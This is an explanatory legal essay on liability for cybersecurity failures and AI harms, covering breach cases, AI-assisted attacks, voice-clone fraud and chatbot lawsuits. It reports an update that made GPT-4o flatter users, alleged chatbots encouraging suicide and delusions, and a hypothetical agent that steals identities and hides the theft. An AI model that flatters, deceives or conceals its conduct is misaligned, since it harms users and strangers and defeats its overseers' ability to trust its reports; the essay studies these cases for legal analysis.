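*Locking Down “Reasonable” Cybersecurity Duty* (Tschider, 2023) proposes a test with a static part, based on industry practice, and a dynamic part, based on the risk in the particular situation. A retailer that lets staff log in from home with only a password probably fails the static part, since multi-factor login (a password plus a second proof, such as a security key) has been common for years. A retailer with a two-week patching schedule might pass the static part but fail the dynamic one if it knew that attackers were getting much faster. The test fits AI well because it lets the standard rise before the whole industry has changed its practice, but it is a scholar's proposal,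 not settled law.

English customers will usually have to sue under data protection law rather than for negligence. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), hackers had put malicious software on an electronics retailer's tills, and a customer sued for distress. The judge struck out the negligence claim, partly because data protection law already imposed duties on the retailer and partly because negligence law does not compensate for distress alone.

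### When a criminal's attack is no excuse

The retailer will reply that it was a victim too. Tschider has some sympathy with this, and criticises the common assumption that any company with a data breach must have failed. In autumn 2021, attackers used a password-management product to break into at least nine organisations around the world. Tschider notes that attackers this persistent can often defeat strong controls. A company that took reasonable care has a complete defence to negligence, even if it lost its data.

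A crime does not excuse a company whose carelessness left it open to that crime. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a landlord had removed the doorman from an apartment building while assaults and robberies there were increasing. An intruder attacked a tenant in the hallway, and the court held the landlord liable because he knew about the earlier crimes and the tenants could not guard the hallway themselves. A retailer's customers are in a similar position, since they can't patch its servers.

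In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), teenagers broke into an empty cinema in Scotland and started a fire that damaged the neighbours' buildings. The House of Lords held that the owner, which did not know that trespassers had lit fires there before, owed the neighbours no duty to prevent this one. Official warnings about AI make it harder for a company that is attacked to argue that it, too, did not know of the risk.

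### The FTC and California's fixed damages

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair" business practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. This test is quite close to the Hand formula.

In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), hackers broke into a hotel company's systems three times in two years and stole payment details from more than 619,000 consumers. Wyndham argued that the FTC had never told it what security the law required. The appeals court held that Wyndham only needed to know it had to weigh the likely harm against the cost of better security. The court said that after the second attack, it should have been "painfully clear" to Wyndham that a court might find its security inadequate. By the same reasoning, the FTC would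 not need an AI-specific rule before acting.

In a later case, *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the court refused to enforce an FTC order that told a laboratory to run a reasonable security programme without naming anything it had to do or stop doing. The FTC's orders therefore have to be specific, much as a claimant must name a missed precaution. The FTC was specific in January 2022, when it warned companies to fix a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging tool, or face possible action. The law firm Skadden doubts that regulators who have spent months warning about AI-assisted attacks will accept the attacks' novelty as an excuse.

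Customers can't sue under the FTC's statute. Some argue that breaking it is negligence per se. The Equifax judge accepted this argument, but other courts have rejected it.

California gives customers a more direct way to sue. If thieves steal certain unencrypted personal information because a business failed to maintain reasonable security, each affected consumer can claim between $100 and $750 per incident, before a small inflation adjustment, without proving any loss. If a theft affected 200,000 of a retailer's Californian customers, their claims could total $20 million to $150 million. The customers would still have to prove that the security was unreasonable and led to the theft. The statute covers only larger businesses and those that deal heavily in personal data, so it would not apply to most small shops.

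The California statute doesn't define reasonable security. In 2016 the state's attorney general wrote that a company lacked it if it had skipped any applicable item on a well-known list of 20 controls, which included continuous checks for software flaws. A court does not have to follow this view, but under it companies had a duty to look for flaws about a decade before Claude Mythos Preview.

### "Appropriate" security in Europe

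The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires "appropriate" security measures. A company must consider the state of the art, the cost, the type of data and the risk to people. Because the state of the art is only one of these factors, a small shop does not have to buy every new tool that a leading laboratory demonstrates.

The EU's highest court explained the duty in 2023, in a case against the Bulgarian tax agency after hackers published personal data on millions of people. The court held that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation must prove its measures were appropriate. The organisation also can't avoid paying compensation just because criminals did the damage. The burden of proof may matter a great deal in AI cases. If neither side can show how quickly a retailer patched its servers, the claimant may lose in America,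 but the retailer may lose in Europe.

A separate EU directive, NIS2, covers important organisations in sectors such as energy, health and transport. It is more specific than the GDPR, listing measures that include handling software flaws and, where appropriate, multi-factor login. Skadden warns that managers can be personally liable for failures. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to makers of digital products, who must sell them without known exploitable flaws and fix new flaws without delay. Its main requirements apply only from December 2027, so it will do little for people whose data was stolen in 2026.

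Skadden predicts that patching cycles measured in weeks, "rather than minutes", are unlikely to satisfy regulators and customers. Weeks does seem too slow for the most dangerous flaws, but expecting patches within minutes goes too far, since even the US government allows its own agencies days.

Judging by recent fines, British regulators still seem to care most about ordinary security failures. In March 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data regulator, fined the software company Advanced £3.07 million after hackers got in through an account without multi-factor authentication. In October it fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million. Capita's system had raised an alarm within ten minutes of an intrusion, but staff took 58 hours to isolate the infected device. No court or regulator appears to have ruled that "appropriate" security includes scanning with AI.

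### What officials told organisations in 2026

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 30 days to issue directives and guidance for protecting civilian federal systems. CISA also had to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the strongest AI models where appropriate. The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate scanning, confirm flaws and distribute patches.

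Joining the clearinghouse was voluntary, and the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A retailer's customers therefore can't sue the retailer for ignoring the order, but they can use it to show that the danger was public knowledge by June. The order could help either side argue about whether stronger defences were feasible. A community bank hacked on 10 June could cite it as official recognition that banks of its size needed help getting these tools. If CISA later offered the bank a tool and the bank ignored the offer, the bank's customers would cite the order to argue that the bank could have had the tool.

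On 10 June, CISA (2026) told civilian federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer lower-risk ones. According to CyberScoop, the deadline depends on how many of four criteria a flaw meets, including whether the affected device is open to the internet and whether the flaw gives an attacker total control of it. If a flaw meets all four, the agency has three days to fix it and must check whether anyone has already broken in. CISA's 2019 directive allowed 15 days for critical flaws in internet-facing systems.

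| Date in 2026 | Who gave the warning | Audience | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | UK government | Business leaders | Prepare for a rapidly developing threat |
| 2 June | President Trump | Federal agencies | Strengthen defences and share tools with critical services |
| 10 June | CISA | Civilian federal agencies | Fix the most dangerous flaws within three days |
| 2 December | National Security Agency (NSA) | Owners and suppliers of national security systems | Move to quantum-resistant encryption immediately |
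| 3 December | NIST | Public and private organisations | Speed up the same move, starting with critical systems |

None of these warnings bound an ordinary retailer. A claimant could still use CISA's three-day patching deadline as evidence of what a careful organisation can do. But CISA gave agencies 180 days, until 7 December, to start meeting the new deadlines, so a retailer hacked in July could fairly argue that the government had not yet required even its own agencies to patch that quickly.

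### What faster attacks change

Releasing a patch helps attackers as well as defenders, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. AI makes this comparison faster, but attackers were already exploiting patched flaws sooner before the latest models appeared. The security company Mandiant found that, for flaws first exploited after a patch was released, the average time from patch to exploitation fell from 32 days in 2021 and 2022 to five days in 2023.

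Suppose a retailer takes 14 days to install patches and could do it in three. If thieves need 30 days to build an attack, the retailer is safe on either schedule. If they need two days, the retailer is exposed for 12 days on the slower schedule and one day on the faster one. Faster patching costs the same in both cases, but AI has greatly increased its benefit, so the Hand formula may now require it.

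If thieves need only an hour, even the faster schedule leaves the retailer exposed for about three days. Faster patching still helps, but the retailer also needs defences that limit the damage until it installs the patch.

### Patching, scanning and older defences

For most claimants, the best precautions to name are older defences that need no AI, such as multi-factor login and network segmentation. At Equifax, according to a congressional report, the thieves got from one web portal into 48 unrelated databases, so segmentation could have protected much of the data even with the portal unpatched. In 2024, thieves used a stolen password to get into Change Healthcare, an American medical payments company, through a remote-access service that lacked multi-factor login. The theft affected about 190 million people.

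Tschider cites an estimate that 80 percent of cyberattacks are reasonably preventable. The estimate comes from a 2017 interview with one expert, which is too weak a basis for calculating damages. Older defences also have gaps. For example, a second login step doesn't stop an attacker who exploits a flaw in the server without logging in.

A complaint about slow patching is stronger than it used to be, but the retailer may answer that it had too many patches to install. Skadden reports that experts expect AI to cause a "patch wave" that will overwhelm existing procedures. Courts should probably accept this defence from a company that prioritised its patches sensibly. If 2,000 patches arrive in a month and the staff can test only 1,000, they still have plenty of time for the 40 that fix the most dangerous kind of flaw. The defence is therefore good if the thieves used a flaw that had reasonably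 seemed minor, but poor if they used a flaw that one of those 40 would have fixed.

CISA's directive supports this approach, since it tells agencies to put off some repairs. The retailer should keep a dated record of how it ranked the patches.

AI scanning is usually the hardest of these precautions to require, since few companies could scan their code with a Mythos-class model before August 2026. Lack of access is a good reason for not having used such a model, but it doesn't excuse slow patching or missing login controls. No court appears to have held a company negligent for failing to scan its systems with AI.

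### Two demonstrations in cryptography

Companies rely on encryption to keep thieves from reading data and on digital signatures to stop them from forging software updates. Both often use RSA, a method that is secure only if nobody can split a very large number into its two prime factors. On 19 September 2026, Weis (2026) announced in *RSA-896* that he had factored an 896-bit challenge number with Claude. Ivezic (2026) notes in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that Weis used idle graphics processors and that this was the second record in 16 days.

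The result matters to anyone who still uses 1024-bit keys. By the standard formula for the best published method, factoring one takes roughly 30 times as much work as RSA-896, while a 2048-bit key takes tens of billions of times as much. Twelve days before the new record, McPherrin (2026) knew of nobody who had factored a 1024-bit key, but thought a government or another organisation with many computers might be able to (*I’ve factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*). In November, *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported two further ways to make these keys easier to attack. Keys of 2048 bits or more remained secure.

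The duty to replace 1024-bit keys is much older than September 2026, so a claimant shouldn't argue that it began then. Mozilla had warned website security companies not to expect support for 1024-bit root certificates after 2013. NIST's *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* already barred federal agencies from creating signatures with RSA keys shorter than 2048 bits, although they could still check old signatures. Relying mainly on Weis would imply that the company had been careful until he announced his result.

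The factoring of RSA-896 is more useful as evidence against a company that had a reason for keeping its old keys, such as their being built into thousands of payment terminals that would be expensive to replace. Keeping them may have been reasonable when an attack seemed to need a government's resources, but the company should review that decision once an attack takes fewer resources.

The second demonstration should change companies' behaviour much less. In November 2026, Anthropic published a new attack on some problems involving lattices, the mathematical structures behind several standards meant to resist quantum computers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack would need a large quantum computer. Against the current US standards, it would also take vastly more computation than older attacks,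 which are far from practical. NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards.

A retailer that adopted those standards in December 2026 was therefore following good advice. A retailer that cancelled its plans after reading an alarming headline would have a much weaker defence, because CIRG had warned that delay would prolong reliance on systems that a quantum computer could break more easily. CIRG also recommended designs that let a company quickly replace a method that fails, a fairly cheap precaution when building a new system.

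A third discovery is harder to assess. On 2 December, American officials warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, but said these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The NSA did not specify which systems were affected (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said the weaknesses were unrelated to its lattice papers and did not affect the new standards.

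This warning gives a retailer notice of a danger without enough detail to find it, but the retailer can still take the precaution of moving to the new standards. How fast a company must move is uncertain. Anthropic and OpenAI planned to finish their move in the first half of 2027, while another executive order from June gave federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 for their most important systems. The NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later, so a hospital with records that must stay private for decades has reason to move sooner than a shop that keeps only recent orders.

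### Cloned voices and faces

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, joined a video call with fakes that looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers totalling about $25 million to the fraudsters.

In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, governs most business wire transfers. It largely replaces negligence in disputes between a bank and its customer about who bears the loss. The first question is who gave the order:

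- A fraudster clones the treasurer's voice and persuades the bank to send money. The company never authorised this payment, so the bank normally bears the loss.
- A fraudster clones the chief executive's voice and persuades the treasurer to send money. The treasurer had authority to make payments, so the company normally bears the loss, even though somebody tricked him.

A bank can make a company bear the loss from an unauthorised payment if the two had agreed on a "commercially reasonable" security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. The company can shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the fraudster did not get in through the company's people or systems. A judge, not a jury, decides whether the procedure was commercially reasonable. The judge considers the company's wishes, the size and pattern of its payments, the alternatives the bank offered and what similar banks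 use. According to the official commentary, the procedure doesn't have to be the best available.

In *Patco v. People's United Bank* (2012), thieves used an employee's login details to send about $589,000 out of a building company's account in a week. The bank's software had scored the payments as very risky, but nobody looked at the scores. The appeals court held that the bank's security procedure was not commercially reasonable. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), the customer had twice refused a system that required two employees to approve each payment. It then lost $440,000 to a fraudster and could not recover the money from the bank.

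A bank that identifies business customers by voice alone now looks more like the bank in *Patco*. In 2017 a BBC reporter's twin brother got into the reporter's HSBC account by imitating his voice. In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox got past the voice check on his own Lloyds Bank account with a cheap AI clone of his voice. In October 2024 New York's financial regulator advised firms to avoid voice and video as proof of identity and to consider physical security keys instead. The two break-ins show that the danger was foreseeable, and the regulator has named a feasible alternative.

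The bank could answer that many similar banks still use voice checks, which is relevant under Article 4A, and that the voice was only one of several checks. No American court appears to have decided whether a voice check is commercially reasonable now that anyone can clone a voice.

Companies can also sue each other over who bears the loss from a fraud. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a hacker took over a car dealer's email account and sent false payment instructions to the buyer, another dealer, which then sent the hacker about $736,000. The appeals court held that the loss should depend on which dealer could best have prevented the fraud by taking reasonable care, and sent the case back for a trial on that question. The obvious precaution is to telephone the other company on a number already on file. Now that voices can be cloned, recognising a caller's voice is no longer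 much of a precaution, but calling a number on file still works because the employee chooses whom to call.

In *Philipp v Barclays* (2023), fraudsters had persuaded a woman to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. The UK Supreme Court held that her bank had no general duty to protect her from a payment she had authorised. Since October 2024, separate rules have required British banks to reimburse many victims of this kind of fraud, initially up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. Banks can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable.

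These rules cover only payments within the UK, and they protect only consumers, small charities and businesses with fewer than ten employees. A small shop might qualify, but a large retailer or a company like Arup would not. Because the rules apply whether or not the bank was careless, a victim who qualifies does not have to prove that the bank should have expected an AI clone.

### State laws that protect careful firms

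Several American states reward companies for following recognised security frameworks, such as the one NIST publishes:

| State | Protection | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio (2018) | A defence to negligence and other tort claims over a data breach | The company must prove that it followed its written programme |
| Utah (2021) | A similar defence | Not available to a company that knew of the threat and failed to act in a reasonable time |
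| Connecticut (2021) | No punitive damages | Not available for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Texas (2025) | No punitive damages for companies with fewer than 250 employees | The company must meet requirements that depend on its size |

A company that qualifies for the Ohio defence can defeat the whole tort claim, but the defence does not block a claim for California's fixed damages. The frameworks are also rather general. Under NIST's framework, a company should find and manage its flaws, but there is no deadline for fixing them, so the two sides can still argue about whether a month was too long to take.

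Ohio gives companies a year to adopt a revised framework. A year was sensible when security practice changed slowly, but access to Mythos-class scanning went from a few dozen organisations to Anthropic's business customers in under five months. During that year, a company could keep its legal defence while following advice that its own security staff knew was out of date.

Utah's exception deals with this problem better. Suppose a security researcher used an AI model to find a flaw in a Utah retailer's website and sent the retailer a report with a fix. If the retailer did not reply for two months, and thieves used the flaw during that time, it would probably lose the defence. A news story about powerful new models would be much weaker evidence that the retailer knew of the threat. No court appears to have ruled on how specific the warning must be.

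## Judging AI developers and the companies that deploy their models

AI developers often find dangers in their own models before anyone outside the company could, whereas a retailer usually learns about a software flaw from somebody else. Developers' test results and internal messages are therefore usually the best evidence of what they knew.

### What a developer's own tests prove

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their beliefs too readily. The company began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI later said that some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but that it released the update anyway because other test results were good and trial users liked the model. It had no pre-release test designed to catch flattery.

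Someone harmed by that update could use most of this evidence in a negligence claim. The testers' doubts show that OpenAI had some warning, though perhaps not enough to predict an injury. The missing test is a specific precaution that the company didn't take, and the quick withdrawal shows that it could replace a model within days once it decided to. The episode proves much less about harm before the update.

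By October 2025 the company had more precise figures. It estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people. It also reported that the latest version of GPT-5 responded as the company wanted in 91 percent of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent for the previous version.

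After that, OpenAI could hardly argue that it did not expect suicidal people to use ChatGPT. The test results also show that a safer model was feasible by October, though it still sometimes failed. But the company deliberately tested the models on difficult conversations, so both versions presumably failed less often in ordinary use.

*Operational Agency* (2026) proposes using internal risk assessments to supply the numbers for the Hand formula, since they can contain the probabilities and losses that lawyers otherwise have to guess. This would help, but an expert would still have to estimate how often a bad answer leads to an injury, because a 9 percent failure rate in a test does not mean a 9 percent chance of a death.

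The same article treats failure to test rigorously for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) as strong evidence of breach. That seems right if competitors routinely run such tests. A successful jailbreak is weaker evidence, because determined users have also jailbroken carefully tested models.

Warnings about a specific ability are more useful to a claimant than general ones. Ramakrishnan cites OpenAI's statement in February 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and its report in June 2026 that one model had reached that point. By June 2026 at the latest, the company knew which ability it had to guard and would have to explain any failure to control access to it.

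### When a rival already has the safeguard

A developer may admit that it knew of a danger but say that nobody could have done anything about it. The easiest way to rebut this is to point to a competitor that acted. Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would bar people under 18 from open-ended chats. OpenAI had introduced parental controls the month before. Ramakrishnan notes that several developers now monitor conversations for strong signs of distress.

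A claimant suing another chatbot company could use these measures to show what was feasible by late 2025. Rule 407, which limits evidence of repairs made after an accident, would probably not bar this evidence, because most courts apply the rule only to the defendant's own repairs.

The defendant would reply that its product is different. Excluding teenagers costs an entertainment app some revenue, but excluding them from the defendant's product would deprive many pupils of a homework tool. A developer that publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) cannot monitor conversations on other people's computers, so the claimant may have to argue that the developer should not have published the weights.

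The claimant should also specify what happens when the monitor raises an alarm. Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's estimate and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag about nine million people a week, of whom only about one in eight would have shown signs of suicidal intent. The eight million false alarms would be a minor nuisance if each only made the chatbot display a helpline number, but intolerable if each sent the police to someone's home. Whether the monitor passes the Hand formula could therefore depend on the response.

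Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider going further than negligence law. If a developer caused a catastrophe after omitting a concrete precaution that a comparable developer used, it could owe extra damages, and its directors could be personally liable. The claimant would still have to show that the omission was a plausible cause of the catastrophe. This rule would encourage developers to copy the most careful firm, but it might also lead rivals to lobby that firm not to adopt new precautions.

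### What a deployer should have read

Suppose the retailer adds a customer-service chatbot to its website, using a developer's model. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot told a customer that travellers could claim a bereavement discount after their trip. Its answer linked to a page with the correct rule, which did not allow this. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The award was only about C$800, and the decision does not bind American or English courts, but its reasoning would be persuasive in either country.

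Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing its tests and known weaknesses. If the card warns that the model sometimes endorses users' delusions, a company that builds a mental-health app on the model should know this, even if nobody there read the card. A corner shop that buys a ready-made chatbot probably doesn't need to read the card, but the firm that sold it the chatbot should have read it.

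A deployer may also know things that the developer does not. A company that runs a homework app for 12-year-olds knows its users' ages, while the developer may have tested the model only on adults' questions. The company can take specific precautions, most of them fairly cheap: it can restrict the topics, test the model with children's questions and decline an update until it has repeated the tests.

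Responsibility normally stays with whichever organization made the mistake. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly retrains a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases. If a patient gets the wrong diagnosis, the university may be liable, but the developer should not be unless it had reason to expect such carelessness.

A business partner can also have actual knowledge that the developer skipped a precaution. In a pending suit, the executor of the estate of a woman killed by her son alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the son's delusions about her. The executor also alleges that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, approved the release of GPT-4o through a joint safety board while knowing that OpenAI had cut its testing short.

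### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Many scholars would replace negligence with stricter rules for AI. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, partly because it also covers carelessness that involves no sale, such as a developer lending a dangerous model to an outside tester without checking the tester's staff. He cites *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which Florida's highest court held that a laboratory that kept anthrax owed the public a duty to guard against its theft and misuse.

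He also thinks strict liability would make models less useful. Suppose a developer is deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Most people who ask will benefit, but the developer earns little from that. Under strict liability, it would have to pay whenever someone misused an answer, so it would make the model refuse far too often. Under negligence, it pays only if giving the answer was unreasonable.

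Victims of a dishonest AI sales agent recover nothing in negligence. Ramakrishnan shows how odd this is by imagining a stock trader whose escaped parrot makes intelligent-sounding remarks about share prices. Someone who loses money by acting on those remarks cannot sue the trader, because the loss is purely economic. Existing doctrine treats losses caused by a carelessly trained AI fraudster in much the same way.

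His solution is a duty to take care not to release AI agents that commit acts that would be serious crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. The duty would cover fraud but not every financial loss a model causes. He finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue a bank for negligently supervising the employee responsible. The bank allegedly had warning signs about that employee, so a developer whose tests had shown its model deceiving people would be in a similar position.

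### Letting a malfunction speak for itself

Ramakrishnan's most practical proposal is that a clear malfunction should be enough to get a claimant to a jury. A malfunction could be defined as behaviour that would be a crime or intentional tort if a person did it, that violates clear public expectations of safety, or that contradicts the developer's specific intentions. A chatbot that urges a child towards suicide malfunctions under any of these definitions, while a medical chatbot that suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis probably does not.

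The proposal would save claimants the cost of finding an expert willing to testify against a leading developer. Ramakrishnan observes that many independent testers used to work for such developers, may still own shares in them, and depend on them for access to models.

Whether a malfunction is good evidence of carelessness depends on how much care reduces malfunctions. Suppose careless developers' models encourage suicide in ten of every 100 million conversations, careful developers' models do so in one, and each group handles the same number of conversations. A given malfunction then has a 91 percent chance of coming from a careless developer. If careful developers' models do so in eight of every 100 million instead, the chance falls to 56 percent. The proposal therefore suits failures that careful developers have mostly learned to prevent. Ramakrishnan's stronger version, which would make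 the developer prove that it took reasonable care, would be harsh on a careful developer in the second situation.

### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Liability* that courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to ask whether an AI developer used well-established safety methods, but not whether it should have built the system at all, given how little anyone knows about controlling it.

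Weil gives the example of a user who asks an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides to steal strangers' identities and hides the theft, so the user could not have discovered it by taking reasonable care. To win a negligence claim against the developer, the victims would have to name a precaution that would have prevented the theft, and there may not be one. Under Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which he helped design, the developer would have to pay if the victims proved that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen that conduct.

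Strict liability already applies to some dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* adds a comparison to nuclear waste, which remains hazardous even when the people handling it take every precaution.

Courts may not accept these comparisons. Ramakrishnan points out that courts have generally imposed this kind of liability on people who use dangerous things, not on those who sell them, and that under the Third Restatement this liability cannot apply to an activity in common use. Legislatures could ignore both limits, but they would have to decide which abilities count as abnormally dangerous. A model that can attack a power grid by itself probably qualifies, but it is less clear whether one that finds flaws in complicated software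 does.

Weil's best argument is that an unhappy customer can switch to another chatbot, but a stranger whose identity is stolen never chose one. He has answered the objection that strict liability suppresses useful models by proposing that governments subsidise the benefits directly. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not help, because the developer would still save money by making its model refuse each risky question. This reply is strong for everyday advice but much less persuasive for an agent that steals identities, since the public gets no benefit from the theft.

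The disagreement also affects the malfunction proposal. If Weil is right that nobody knows how to prevent some failures, those failures are weak evidence that the developer was careless, and the proposal would in effect impose strict liability. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would use different rules for different kinds of AI harm. In Weil's example of the identity thief, strict liability seems fairer than an elaborate search for fault, while negligence seems better for medical advice.

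### Disasters larger than the company

Strict liability has a further problem when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. Ramakrishnan imagines a company worth $5 billion choosing between three safety programmes to reduce the risk of a $200 billion disaster. The last two columns below add each programme's cost to the average loss, with the company's own loss capped at $5 billion.

| Programme | Price | Chance of disaster | Total cost to society | Cost to the company under strict liability |
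|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society would be best off with the comprehensive programme, but under strict liability the company would choose the basic one. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence does better because a careful company can avoid liability. If courts required the advanced programme, the company could spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is cheaper than $60 million.

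But on these figures the Hand formula requires the comprehensive programme, since spending the extra $150 million would prevent $800 million in expected losses. Complying would cost the company $200 million, so it would still save money by choosing the basic programme and risking bankruptcy. A negligence rule is therefore an improvement only when the required precaution is fairly cheap compared with what the company could lose. Ramakrishnan himself concludes that neither rule can control risks of this size without regulation.

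### When the release itself is the breach

Courts can find that a company should not have sold something at all. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it starts or continues to sell a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In the English case *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball flew out of a ground and hit a woman in the road. The club won because this happened rarely, but Lord Reid said a club that could not play without creating a substantial risk should not play there at all.

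Ramakrishnan uses these cases to answer Weil. He thinks a developer that released a dangerous model could not escape liability by arguing that nobody knew how to make it safer, and that this argument would invite punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct. He found no AI developer that had tried this defence. Developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions.

However, both cases set a high bar. Hardly any AI model is too harmful for anyone to use, and a judge may be reluctant to let one jury decide whether hundreds of millions of people should have access to a chatbot. Claimants will usually do better with a narrower claim, such as that the developer should have waited two weeks to finish its tests, kept the model from children, or released it first to a few vetted companies.

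The benefits of a release can also change. Ramakrishnan expects models with strong hacking abilities to become common, and releasing another may then help defenders more than it helps thieves. A release that is careless one year could therefore be reasonable two years later.

Continuing to run a model counts as a new decision each time the developer learns something important. A company that hosts its own model can restrict or withdraw it, as OpenAI did with the update that made its model flatter users. A developer cannot recall weights that others have downloaded, so it should investigate more thoroughly before publishing them.

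Withdrawing a model can also harm users. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users wrote that they had lost a friend or a partner, and the company brought the model back. A court judging that decision would have to consider the distress of attached users as well as the danger to vulnerable ones. Keeping the model available to adults, with better monitoring, might have reduced both, but a claimant would have to show that this was feasible at the time.

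### Why a developer may prefer not to look

Ramakrishnan explains that a developer's test results can help claimants prove that a model caused their injuries, and can expose the company to punitive damages by showing that it knew of the risk. This gives developers a reason not to test. Drug and car makers have the same reason, but regulators can force them to test and report the results. He considers the problem worse for AI because the public depends on a few companies to discover what their models can do.

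Strict liability would only partly solve this. The developer would have less reason to hide its carelessness, but more reason to avoid learning that its model had caused harm. It might even prefer to publish a model's weights, because victims of a cyberattack could then struggle to prove which model the attacker had used. Under a negligence rule, the developer would at least have to defend its decision to publish them.

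*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) is more optimistic. It draws on case studies from nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that careful records reduce the liability of responsible developers. A developer whose records prove that it discovered a danger in March and fixed it in April is indeed in a strong position. But a developer that found the same danger in a test and released the model anyway would have been better off legally if it had never run the test, at least if nobody could show that a reasonable developer would have run it.

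Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures impose extra damages on developers that fail to look for injuries they have caused, to report them or to hire independent evaluators. These penalties would make ignorance more expensive, but they would apply only after someone was hurt and won a lawsuit. He therefore thinks governments must require testing in advance. California's SB 53 requires some of this from the largest developers, and the White House Accord relies on voluntary promises. In 2024 he wrote that such regulation might be premature, but he now considers it urgent because dangerous abilities are emerging.

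### Treating AI engineers as professionals

Courts could instead judge AI engineers as they judge doctors. The profession, rather than a jury, would then set the standard of care, according to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work.

*AI Malpractice* (Choi 2024) proposes changing the liability rule as the field matures. Choi favours strict liability for now. Later, courts would apply the professional standard to questions that require judgement and divide experts, and ordinary reasonable care where experts agree on a baseline. A developer that skipped a test everyone considers basic would then face the ordinary standard, but one that chose between two disputed training methods could defend its choice by showing that respected colleagues would have done the same.

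Sharma (2025) proposes making AI engineering a licensed profession, with ethical duties similar to a doctor's, before changing the standard of care. She argues that a new standard would achieve little without institutions to train and discipline engineers. A licence could give some protection to an engineer who objects to a rushed release, and an employer could not easily replace a whole team of licensed engineers who refused to approve the release.

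*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that developers might rely on the *Bolam* test in England. That seems premature, because most of the relevant experts work for a handful of competing companies and no independent body can discipline them. If those companies all shortened their testing to keep up with one another, *Bolam* might protect them all, while a court following *The T.J. Hooper* could find them all careless. The article also warns against letting developers confidently predict a model's benefits while claiming that its harms are unpredictable.

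### The chatbot cases so far

Nearly everything in the chatbot lawsuits is still an allegation. This is how the main cases stood in early December 2026:

| Case | What the claimants allege | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | A chatbot contributed to a 14-year-old's suicide | The judge let most claims proceed in May 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 |
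| *Raine v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT encouraged a 16-year-old's suicide after OpenAI rushed its safety tests | OpenAI denies liability |
| Coordinated San Francisco cases | ChatGPT drove users to self-harm, suicide or delusions | Claimants filed four more suits in October 2026 |
| Suits by eight states | OpenAI made false claims about safety and mishandled children's data | The states sued on 14 October 2026 |
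| Florida State University shooting | ChatGPT encouraged the gunman | OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case |

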